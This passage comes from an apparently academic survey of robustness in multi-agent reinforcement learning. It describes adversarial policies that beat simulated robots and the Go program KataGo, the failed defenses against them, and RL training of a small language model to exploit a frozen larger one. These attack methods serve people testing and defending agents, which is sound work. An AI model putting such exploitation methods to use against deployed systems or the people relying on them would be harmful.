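In games such as chess and Go, which have no hidden information or dice, exploitability is a coarse measure, because a strong program that loses to one very clever sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to learn the winning response. Their chess exploiter beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 batches of data but not one that had trained for 100,000. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the better agent and so had no reward to learn from, in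 which case its failure reflects its own limits more than the agent's strength.

Training a new exploiter is now common practice in games too large for exact calculation. *NashPG* (2025) trains each exploiter for 10,000 updates against the frozen policy and also compares methods in direct matches. *Reinforcement Learning* trains exploiters until they stop improving. They beat the highest-rated policy from every self-play or population-based method tested, so none of those policies was close to an equilibrium. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters earned about 1.0 a round against an early version of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 against later versions. However, these exploiters had small networks and may have missed subtler weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which takes less computation because it searches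 for game situations that the agent handles badly instead of training an opponent.

### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found exploiters that won without being better players or even playing the game in any recognizable way. The victims, their term for the agents under attack, were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps against one frozen victim. It could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues argue that frozen victims are realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

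In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by feeding it a fixed reading for the opponent's position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, so the attacker must have been winning by affecting what the runner saw. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. Unfamiliar behavior alone was therefore not enough to cause the falls, and the attacker had found particular postures that the runner's network could not handle.

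The trick did not always work. In sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle a kneeling attacker. But against two other victims, attackers won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did. Attackers also did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions to vary.

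Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in the runner game from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to deal with a normal blocker. Mixing in games against the normal blocker prevented most of the forgetting, though that blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against both retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original had. They did so by tripping the runners, which could no longer be confused from a distance.

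### How the attack on KataGo works

The robots were not especially good at their games, so a strong agent might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

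The attack, which they call victim-play, changes ordinary self-play in a few ways:

- The attacker plays its training games against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because it should learn to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
- When the attacker looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. It can run the network but cannot see the numbers inside it.
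- It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to a stronger version, or one that searches more, each time it wins often enough. Without this it would lose nearly every game at the start and learn slowly.

The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The Go exploiter in Timbers and colleagues' study had won in a similar way, by using rules that count stones a human player would remove as dead. It is fair to dismiss such wins as a technicality, so Wang and colleagues programmed KataGo not to pass while passing could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, and they then trained a second attacker against it.

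The second attack exploits a real flaw in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

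This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by later estimates. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, while KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs in the world and beats professionals, so the results form a non-transitive cycle. More search helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

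### Whether the attack transfers

The attacker itself learned to beat one opponent, and its losses to amateurs show how little of its skill is general. It may still beat other programs, though, if they share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player who loses to amateurs would normally win almost none. The attacker was also at a disadvantage in these games because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

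A Go expert who co-wrote the paper had much more success with the same idea. He studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

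So the weakness was common to many programs, but the attacker's way of reaching it was mostly specific to KataGo. The expert knew what he was trying to build and could adapt when a program replied differently. He was also far better at ordinary Go than the attacker, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the unchanged attack's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero badly understated the danger, and a low win rate of this kind does not show that a system lacks the weakness. Because the expert learned the attack from games against an open-source program, keeping a system's network private may not protect it.

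Exploitation can transfer better to new opponents when the agent learns to infer how its current opponent plays. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent against several kinds of weak player and gave it a record of earlier hands against its current opponent. The agent also won extra against weak players it had not met in training, and this depended on having the record. Both games were toy versions of poker, and the researchers wrote the weak players by hand.

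### Three defenses and how they failed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings in them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo using 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and also tested two other defenses. The table shows the compute used to train each attacker, including the earlier networks it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

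| Defense | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same victim and attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same victim and attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Same victim, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

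After KataGo trained on ring positions, the original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that attacker against the defended program, using 8% as much computation as the defense had, and its win rate rose back up to 92%. Its new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one. They also found a "gift" attack that needs no ring. KataGo pointlessly offers two stones for capture and then cannot take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

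The second defense was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim against the latest attacker, which supplied 18% of its games, and then trained the attacker against the improved victim. The final victim lost only a few percent of its games to any of the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered rings. The new attacker never played the victims from the intermediate rounds, but it found its own version of the ring attack and won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits. Its training took under 5% of the computation used for the defense. The victim also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play during the arms race, and the undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

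For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program, and a retrained one won 78%. This is good evidence that convolution is not the cause. It is weaker evidence about how much computation an attack needs, because the victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the attacker, counting its earlier training against KataGo, for 2,632. The retraining alone used less computation than the victim's training.

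Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. Two copies of the same program misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to exploit the other's mistake.

### What a defense against one attacker teaches

Like the air-hockey specialist, each defended program became very good against the opponents in its training games, but its record against them did little to predict how it would do against the next one. Unlike the specialist's new opponent, though, the programs' new opponents would hardly have seemed new to a human. The attackers' rings varied in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but the right reply was nearly always to capture the stones inside before losing the ring. An amateur who has heard this once can defend against all the ring attacks. The networks trained on a great many rings, yet they seem to have learned particular kinds of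 ring rather than the general rule.

In the arms race, later versions of both the victim and the attacker beat earlier versions of their opponent. A developer who tested only against attackers from previous rounds would have seen steady progress and concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The informative test used an attacker trained from a different starting point after the defense was finished.

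Retrained agents show some signs of partial learning. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner no longer fell over when it saw an opponent in an odd posture, so new attackers needed physical contact to beat it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computation than finding a new one, by a factor of 18 in their arms race. They conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if someone can generate attacks with less computation. Another possibility is to train against a varied population of opponents, as in league training.

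### How much harder the attacks became

All these defenses arguably helped in practice, because they made KataGo harder to attack. The original attacker won 72% of games against the undefended program even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits. After the arms race, the final attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, and more training did not help the attacker. Against the December 2023 network, the best attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% as KataGo's visits rose from 4,096 to 65,536. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation to gain each percentage point of win rate against a network trained on ring positions, and they consider it plausible that much more of this training would make the computation needed for an attack impractical.

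This reply is right about the trend, but considerable risk remains. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, so most users have no reason to run it at 4,096, let alone 65,536. The trend is also uneven. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from both of the attacks that beat its predecessor, but a new ring attack still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The measured difficulty of attacking a network is also only the difficulty of the easiest attack found so far. The 4% may mean that the victim is hard to beat at 4,096 visits or that this attacker got stuck. Another attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits, which makes the second explanation more likely.

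*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, describes KataGo's defenses as harder to attack but incomplete. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how a version from 2025 or 2026 would do. Tseng and colleagues mention one promising result from another group. That group's mixed convolutional and transformer network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable.

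### Exploiting a frozen language model

Researchers can train a best response to a language model in the same way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used RL to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. They played Trust-and-Split, a game in which both players can do well by cooperating. As training went on, the small model's reward rose and the large model's fell. The same happened against GPT-5 nano. Both opponents used low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when they reason for longer.

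A third opponent, trained with a method called Advantage Alignment, resisted exploitation. It played roughly tit for tat, cooperating with partners who cooperated and retaliating against those who did not. The model trained against it ended up cooperating because that gave it the highest reward.

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer in much the same way as these exploiters, using RL against a fixed language model. Its mean reward of 0.77 is therefore also a lower bound on the share of the surplus a buyer can get from that seller. The KataGo attacker shows that an agent can score very high against a fixed opponent with almost no general skill, though there is no evidence so far that the buyer is an equally extreme case.

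In general-sum games like these, searching for a best response can also miss the opponent that would hurt the agent most. In poker or Go, an opponent that maximizes its own reward also minimizes the agent's, but in a general-sum game, an exploiter trained only on its own reward has no incentive to find moves that hurt both sides. The tit-for-tat agent's result shows that a selfish opponent learned to cooperate with it. An opponent willing to lose reward to harm the agent might have learned a different strategy.

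## Choosing training opponents so that skill carries over

KataGo trained against copies of itself, and the air-hockey specialist trained against a single controller. To make skill carry over better, a developer can change the agent's training opponents. The options range from one frozen opponent to a league of agents trained to find each other's weaknesses, and the broader ones require more computation.

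### One fixed opponent

Training against a frozen opponent takes less compute because only one agent learns. It is also stable because the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a rising score means the learner is getting better at that problem. When both sides are learning, a win rate stuck at 50% may mean that both are improving or that neither is.

A frozen opponent also helps to prevent private conventions. Two language models that learn to negotiate with each other might earn reward by both treating some odd phrase as an offer to split the difference, even though it means nothing to anyone else. A frozen model cannot learn a new convention, so the learner has to use signals that already work on it. With an ordinary language model, these will mostly be ordinary English. This protection is incomplete because a frozen network can still react in unintended ways, as the runner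 did when it saw a robot lying on the ground.

The agent may still learn only its one opponent's habits. An obvious response is to train it against the best opponent available, assuming that an agent that can handle perfect play can handle weaker play.

### Training against a perfect attacker

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) tested this theory in a game with a known perfect strategy. Pieces stand on the levels of a board. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches the top.

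If the defender chose at random, a piece d levels from the top would have a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of getting there. The potential of a set is the sum of these chances over its pieces:

φ = Σᵢ 2^(−dᵢ)

When the total potential is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential. The surviving set has at most half of the total, and moving its pieces up a level doubles its potential, so the total stays below 1. A piece at the top would have a potential of 1, so no piece can get there. Suppose one piece is one level from the top, worth 1/2, and three pieces are three levels away, worth 3/8 together. If the attacker separates the one from the three, the defender should destroy the one. The three then move up and are worth 3/4 together.

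A perfect attacker makes the two sets as equal as possible. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against this attacker, from positions with a potential of 0.95, then tested them against an attacker that makes lopsided divisions, with 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set. The defenders did much worse against the second attacker, even though lopsided divisions should be easier to judge. This is probably because a perfect attacker rarely makes such divisions, so the defenders had little practice with them. Some defenders even preferred destroying an empty set to destroying a set with one piece in it.

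Another group of defenders trained alongside an attacker that was also learning. They did noticeably better against the lopsided attacker, which was also new to them. The learning attacker was weaker than the perfect one and sometimes lost from positions that perfect play always wins, but its mistakes probably exposed the defenders to a wider range of positions.

Strength and diversity are therefore separate advantages in a training opponent. A strong opponent punishes mistakes in the positions it creates, but it may create only a few kinds of position. The experiment shows that training against perfect play doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle weaker opponents. It used one simple game and one unfamiliar attacker, so it doesn't show how to balance strength against diversity elsewhere.

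### The latest copy and pools of past copies

Self-play against the agent's latest copy takes little more compute than training against a fixed opponent, and the opponent is always about as strong as the agent. But the agent may forget how to beat strategies that its current copy no longer uses, and so cycle through the same strategies without getting better.

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, compared ways of choosing past copies in a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, in which agents remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 snapshots of each agent during training and played the snapshots against each other:

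- With the latest copy as the only opponent, each snapshot beat the one just before it, but nearly all of them alternated between beating and losing to snapshots from other stages of training.
- With opponents drawn from the more recent half of the agent's history, snapshots beat the copies in that half and lost to copies that had just dropped out of it.
- With opponents drawn from the whole history, snapshots beat most earlier ones and lost to later ones, as they should if the agent is steadily improving.

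These results come from one training run per method, though Hernandez and colleagues describe them as typical of many runs.

Choosing opponents from the whole training history resembles fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which a player repeatedly plays the best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The drawback is that the agent spends many of its games against opponents it learned to beat long ago.

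Many developers therefore choose the latest copy as the opponent more often than earlier ones. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey, using the latest copy in 60% to 80% of games. The final agents won or drew more than half of their games against each earlier snapshot. Four people also played the wrestling agent five times each and won two of the 20 games. The human games are better evidence of transfer because the snapshots came from the pool the agents trained against, but four people is a small sample.

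A pool of past copies protects against forgetting. It does less about weaknesses that all the copies share, probably including KataGo's trouble with rings.

### OpenAI Five meets the public

In April 2019, OpenAI held a large public test of OpenAI Five, an agent trained in this way to play Dota 2, a video game between teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent played 80% of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older versions, with random variation in the characters and their equipment. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 on April 13.

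OpenAI knew that people could beat its earlier bot for one-on-one games with clever strategies, and it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days partly to find out if the same was true of the new system. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. This counts 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, and without them it won 99.0%.

The 42 losses were unevenly spread among teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that 29 teams won at least once and that one of them won ten games. GamesBeat counted four teams that won at least two games in a row. With a 1% chance of winning each game, a team would need to play about 1,000 games to expect ten wins, so the team with ten wins had clearly found something that worked repeatedly.

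The team may have found a weakness in OpenAI Five's play, or it may have been very good at Dota 2. The players who beat OpenAI Five were mostly strong, and 63% held the game's highest rank. We can't tell from the win counts which explanation is right. The 99.4% win rate is an average over all opponents, and someone who could choose which team played would have won far more than 0.6% of games. People also had only four days to look for weaknesses, whereas an automated attacker can play millions of games.

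### Policy-space response oracles

Past copies are all snapshots of a single line of development. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead build a population out of separately trained best responses. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, usually RL. Each round has four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and enter their average scores in a payoff table.
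2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute a mixture of policies for it, such as its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

Take rock-paper-scissors, but suppose that rock wins 2 points from scissors instead of 1. The full table, with the score of the policy on the left, is:

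| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 |

The population starts with a single policy, always-rock, so only the top left cell is known. In the first round, the new policy trains against rock and learns to play paper. This fills in the four cells for rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this smaller game is to play paper every time. In the second round, the new policy trains against paper and learns to play scissors, which completes the table. The equilibrium is now to play paper half of the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. No policy can average more than 0 against this mixture, so the process can stop.

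Self-play against the latest copy would have trained next against scissors alone and returned to rock. A pool with equal weights would also have returned to rock, which earns

⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = +⅓

against an equal mixture of the three. Fictitious play gets to the right proportions eventually, but only by adding the same three policies again and again. Lanctot and colleagues show that all these methods are the same loop with different rules for the mixture in step 2.

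The grid-world experiments used a faster version that trains ten levels of policies in parallel, each against a mixture that includes the levels below. This training cut the cross-play loss on the largest laser tag map from 72% to 15%. The combined score with a training partner fell from 20.15 to 18.72, while the score with unfamiliar agents rose from 5.71 to 15.90. Three levels reduced the loss to 25% and five reduced it to 16%, so the last five levels added very little.

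In pathfind, where unfamiliar partners had hardly affected scores, the same method lowered scores by 17% with training partners and by 14% with others. It seems that training with a wider range of partners can lower scores in games where unfamiliar partners make little difference. A cross-play table made beforehand would show which games those are.

### Where population training falls short

PSRO needs a lot of training because each round requires a new RL run for every player. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026), the original PSRO used two million training games for Leduc poker. The paper's variant trains both players' new policies on the same recorded games, with some exploration added so that the recordings cover more situations. It came close to the original's accuracy with half as many games. In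 three simulated environments with continuous movement, agents trained by either version were harder to exploit than agents trained by two standard methods that don't use a population.

The payoff table also grows quickly as players are added. With ten policies each, two players need 100 cells and five players need 100,000. In the worst case, the process has to add every possible policy before it reaches an equilibrium, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

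Lanctot and colleagues also point out a problem with using the equilibrium in step 2. The new policy never trains against a policy that has no weight in the equilibrium, so it may do badly in situations that only such a policy would create. In general-sum games, the new policy may fit one equilibrium and fail in others, as in the $10 demand game. To address this, they give every policy in the population a minimum probability.

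In Hernandez and colleagues' comparison, PSRO improved less steadily than training against the pool of all past copies. In Lanctot and colleagues' poker experiments, PSRO won more from fixed opponents than a neural version of fictitious play did, but its policies were easier to exploit.

Recent work keeps the loop but uses language models to write its components. *COvolve* (2026) uses them to write both the policies and the environments for testing them, and treats the two as opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each best response as a computer program, which people can read and check.

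### AlphaStar's league

PSRO trains each new policy to do well against a mixture. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, added agents whose job was only to find weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three types of agent:

- Main agents were the ones meant to play people. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every type. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
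- Main exploiters trained only against main agents. When one could beat all the main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started over from a network that imitated human players.
- League exploiters trained against everybody in the league, to find weaknesses that its members shared. They sometimes started over too.

An exploiter could be useful without being good in general. If it found a strange attack that worked on the main agents, they had to learn to stop it.

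Main agents also played difficult opponents more often. A past player's weight in the draw was (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With p = 1, an agent that beats three past players 99%, 90% and 40% of the time would play them in about 1%, 14% and 85% of its games. With equal weights, a rare but effective attack would make up a tiny share of training, and an agent could keep a high average win rate while ignoring it.

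Smaller experiments tested what each part of the league contributed:

| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The last column shows the expected result against another population when each side uses its best mixture of players. This rose much more sharply than the Elo rating, which suggests that the exploiters mainly made the league harder to exploit and did less to improve its average play.

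Vinyals and colleagues also varied how main agents chose their opponents. Self-play against the latest copy reached an Elo of 1519, but the agent's win rate against whichever past version beat it most often averaged only 46% over training. Choosing equally among all past players raised that win rate to about 70% but lowered Elo to 1143. Splitting games evenly between self-play and a selection weighted towards difficult opponents gave an Elo of 1540 and a win rate of 71%.

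These experiments used one map and one of the game's three races. The players used to measure Elo included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so a league that trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage in the test. More independent evidence comes from tests against 17 held-out agents, each of which followed a particular human strategy, such as an early rush. The main agents got better against these as training went on.

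Much of the league's variety came from human data. Every agent started by imitating human games, and training penalized it for moving too far from human play. Without human data, the Elo rating was 149 instead of 1540, so a league might do much worse in a field without records of human play.

The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 specialized processors. The final main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's public servers. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

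Restarting exploiters adds attacks from fresh starting points. The arms race over KataGo lacked such attacks, but nobody has shown that a league would have fixed KataGo. A league still needs to be tested with an independent attack after training, because the exploiters described in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* also beat policies from population-based methods.

### Adapting during a match

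The methods so far aim to produce a policy that is ready for any opponent before the match starts. There are also several ways to build an agent that identifies its opponent during the match and adapts its play.

In opponent modeling, the agent estimates its opponent's strategy or intentions as it plays and chooses its moves accordingly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* added this to AlphaStar's league so that agents would respond more to what an opponent was doing at the time. These methods still depend on varied training opponents, because an agent that has met only one style isn't rewarded for recognizing others. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates variety by rewarding each new training opponent for acting differently from the average of the earlier ones. For its tests in Kuhn poker, a three-card game,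 it divides the opponent's possible strategies into six regions that each call for a different counter-strategy. It then draws one unfamiliar test opponent from each region, which keeps near-copies out of the test set.

Meta-learning directly trains an agent to adapt. The agent plays whole matches against many opponents and remembers what has happened so far. Because its reward covers the entire match, it can do better overall by using the first few rounds to find out how the opponent plays. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* is similar in that it has a record of earlier hands.

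A language model may be able to adapt with no further training, because it can read the match so far as text and continue the pattern. Hennes and colleagues compared this approach with population training in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 rounds. The opponents were 43 programs, most of them with some pattern to discover, and none of the agents had trained against them. Google's Gemma 3 model, in its 27-billion-parameter version, read the history and predicted the opponent's next move, and the software played whatever beat that move. A selection of the results, in points per match, is:

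| Agent | Average over the 43 programs | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| PSRO with programs from an evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with programs revised when they lose | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Q-learning, a standard RL method | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 reading the history | 193.2 | 67.2 |

A player who picks moves at random would average 0. The neural version of PSRO scored lower, even though it had trained against a population of opponents. Those opponents all came from its own training and may have had little in common with programs that people wrote. This version of PSRO was also a baseline in a paper about a competing method, so a more careful implementation might do better.

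The two rows for written programs again show that strength and diversity don't always go together. The evolutionary search is the more powerful way of finding a best response, and it produced the agent that was harder to exploit, but that agent won less than a third as much on average as the other. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents get little weight in the equilibrium, so the search gains little from learning to beat them.

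Of these five, Gemma won the most on average, but it also lost more to its worst opponent than any except the neural version of PSRO. The choice between always-paper and the uniform mixture involves the same trade-off. Gemma's training data may also have raised its average, because the 43 programs come from public competitions held around 2000.

Adaptation also takes time. With the earlier opponent who plays rock half the time, it takes about 50 rounds on average before the evidence favors that pattern over random play by 20 to 1. That leaves plenty of time to profit from the discovery in a match of 1,000 rounds, but not in a match of ten.

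A negotiation may last only a few messages, but each message can reveal much more about an opponent than a single throw in rock-paper-scissors. A message can also be deliberately misleading. A seller with plenty of room to cut the price may act as if it is about to walk away, and a buyer that adapts to what it reads may raise its offer when it should have waited.

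## Playing with strangers when both sides can gain

The minimax guarantee helps little when both sides can gain. Such games often have several equilibria, and agents that have learned different ones can fail when they play each other, as in the $10 demand game. Game theorists call this the equilibrium-selection problem.

### Two good agents that fail together

Suppose two companies want to connect their ordering systems. Each has to choose format X or format Y without knowing the other's choice, and the systems work only if the formats match. Each cell gives company 1's payoff and then company 2's:

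| | Company 2 picks X | Company 2 picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 picks X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Company 1 picks Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both companies picking X is an equilibrium, and so is both picking Y, because a company that switched alone would get 0. If company 1 uses an agent that settled on X in self-play and company 2 uses one that settled on Y, both get 0 every time.

Company 1 could instead maximize the average payoff it can guarantee. If it picks X with probability p, it averages 3p when company 2 always picks X and 2(1 − p) when company 2 always picks Y. These are equal at p = 2/5, which guarantees an average of 1.2 whatever company 2 does, but this is less than the 2 it would get in its less preferred equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each company picks its favorite format with probability 3/5, so the formats match only 48% of the time and both companies average 1.2.

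An agent can't work out from these payoffs which format a stranger will pick. It has to know what others usually do, or find out by talking or by playing several rounds.

With more than two players, the problem arises even in zero-sum games, because some players can gain together at the others' expense. Two players who want to attack a third have to agree on where to attack.

### Diplomacy agents trained from scratch

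Diplomacy is a board game that depends on such alliances. Seven players command units on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling a majority of its 34 supply centers. Everyone chooses orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the other player's order. In the full game, players also negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*). Much of the research uses a version without conversation, called no-press Diplomacy.

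Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. Each turn, DORA considers a limited set of orders for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them and plays its own part of that equilibrium. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78%, after an adjustment for luck, over 26 games against top human players, who could practice against it first. However, an agent trained to exploit a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5% of its games.

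In seven-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues seated one agent with six copies of another. A winner takes the whole score, and in a draw the surviving players divide it in proportion to the squares of their supply-center counts. An agent as good as its opponents would average a seventh, or 14.3%. Two of the agents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human data. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot is the stronger of the two.

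| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA got less than an equal share among six SearchBots, and among six DipNets it got less than half of what SearchBot did. Weakness at the seven-player game doesn't seem to explain these results alone, because a lone SearchBot did much worse among six DORAs. Two runs of DORA also each lost heavily when the other outnumbered them. If they differed only in strength, the stronger run should have got more than an equal share.

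Bakhtin and colleagues think each run settled on its own equilibrium. When two allied units attack together, either one can often move while the other supports, with equal effect, and a group of agents can settle on either arrangement. A newcomer who expects the other arrangement wastes its orders. Self-play gives an agent no practice with partners who expect a different arrangement, because its partners always share its habits.

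### Keeping the policy close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues did much better when they started from networks trained on human games. During self-play, this second agent chose only among orders that a fixed, human-trained network proposed. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, which play like humans. SearchBot itself, rebuilt with the newer type of network, scored only 13.9%, so the type of network doesn't explain the gain. The second agent still did badly among six DORAs, which have different habits, scoring 3.2%.

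A related method makes closeness to human play part of what the agent maximizes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a search algorithm of this kind. A network first learns to imitate human games, which gives a probability τ(a) for each action a. The agent then chooses its own probabilities π to maximize

E[u(a)] − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

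where u(a) is the expected payoff of an action, and the KL divergence measures how far π departs from human play. A larger λ makes departures more costly. For a single decision, with the other players' behavior held fixed, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, and λ is 0.1. If the two orders are equally good, the agent also chooses A 90% of the time. If B is worth 0.3 more, its weight is multiplied by e³, or about 20, and the agent chooses it 69% of the time. The agent therefore keeps human habits where the choice makes little difference and departs from them where another order is substantially better.

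According to a 2022 paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, this kind of search predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. The paper also uses the penalty in RL, so an agent can improve through self-play without drifting into conventions people don't share.

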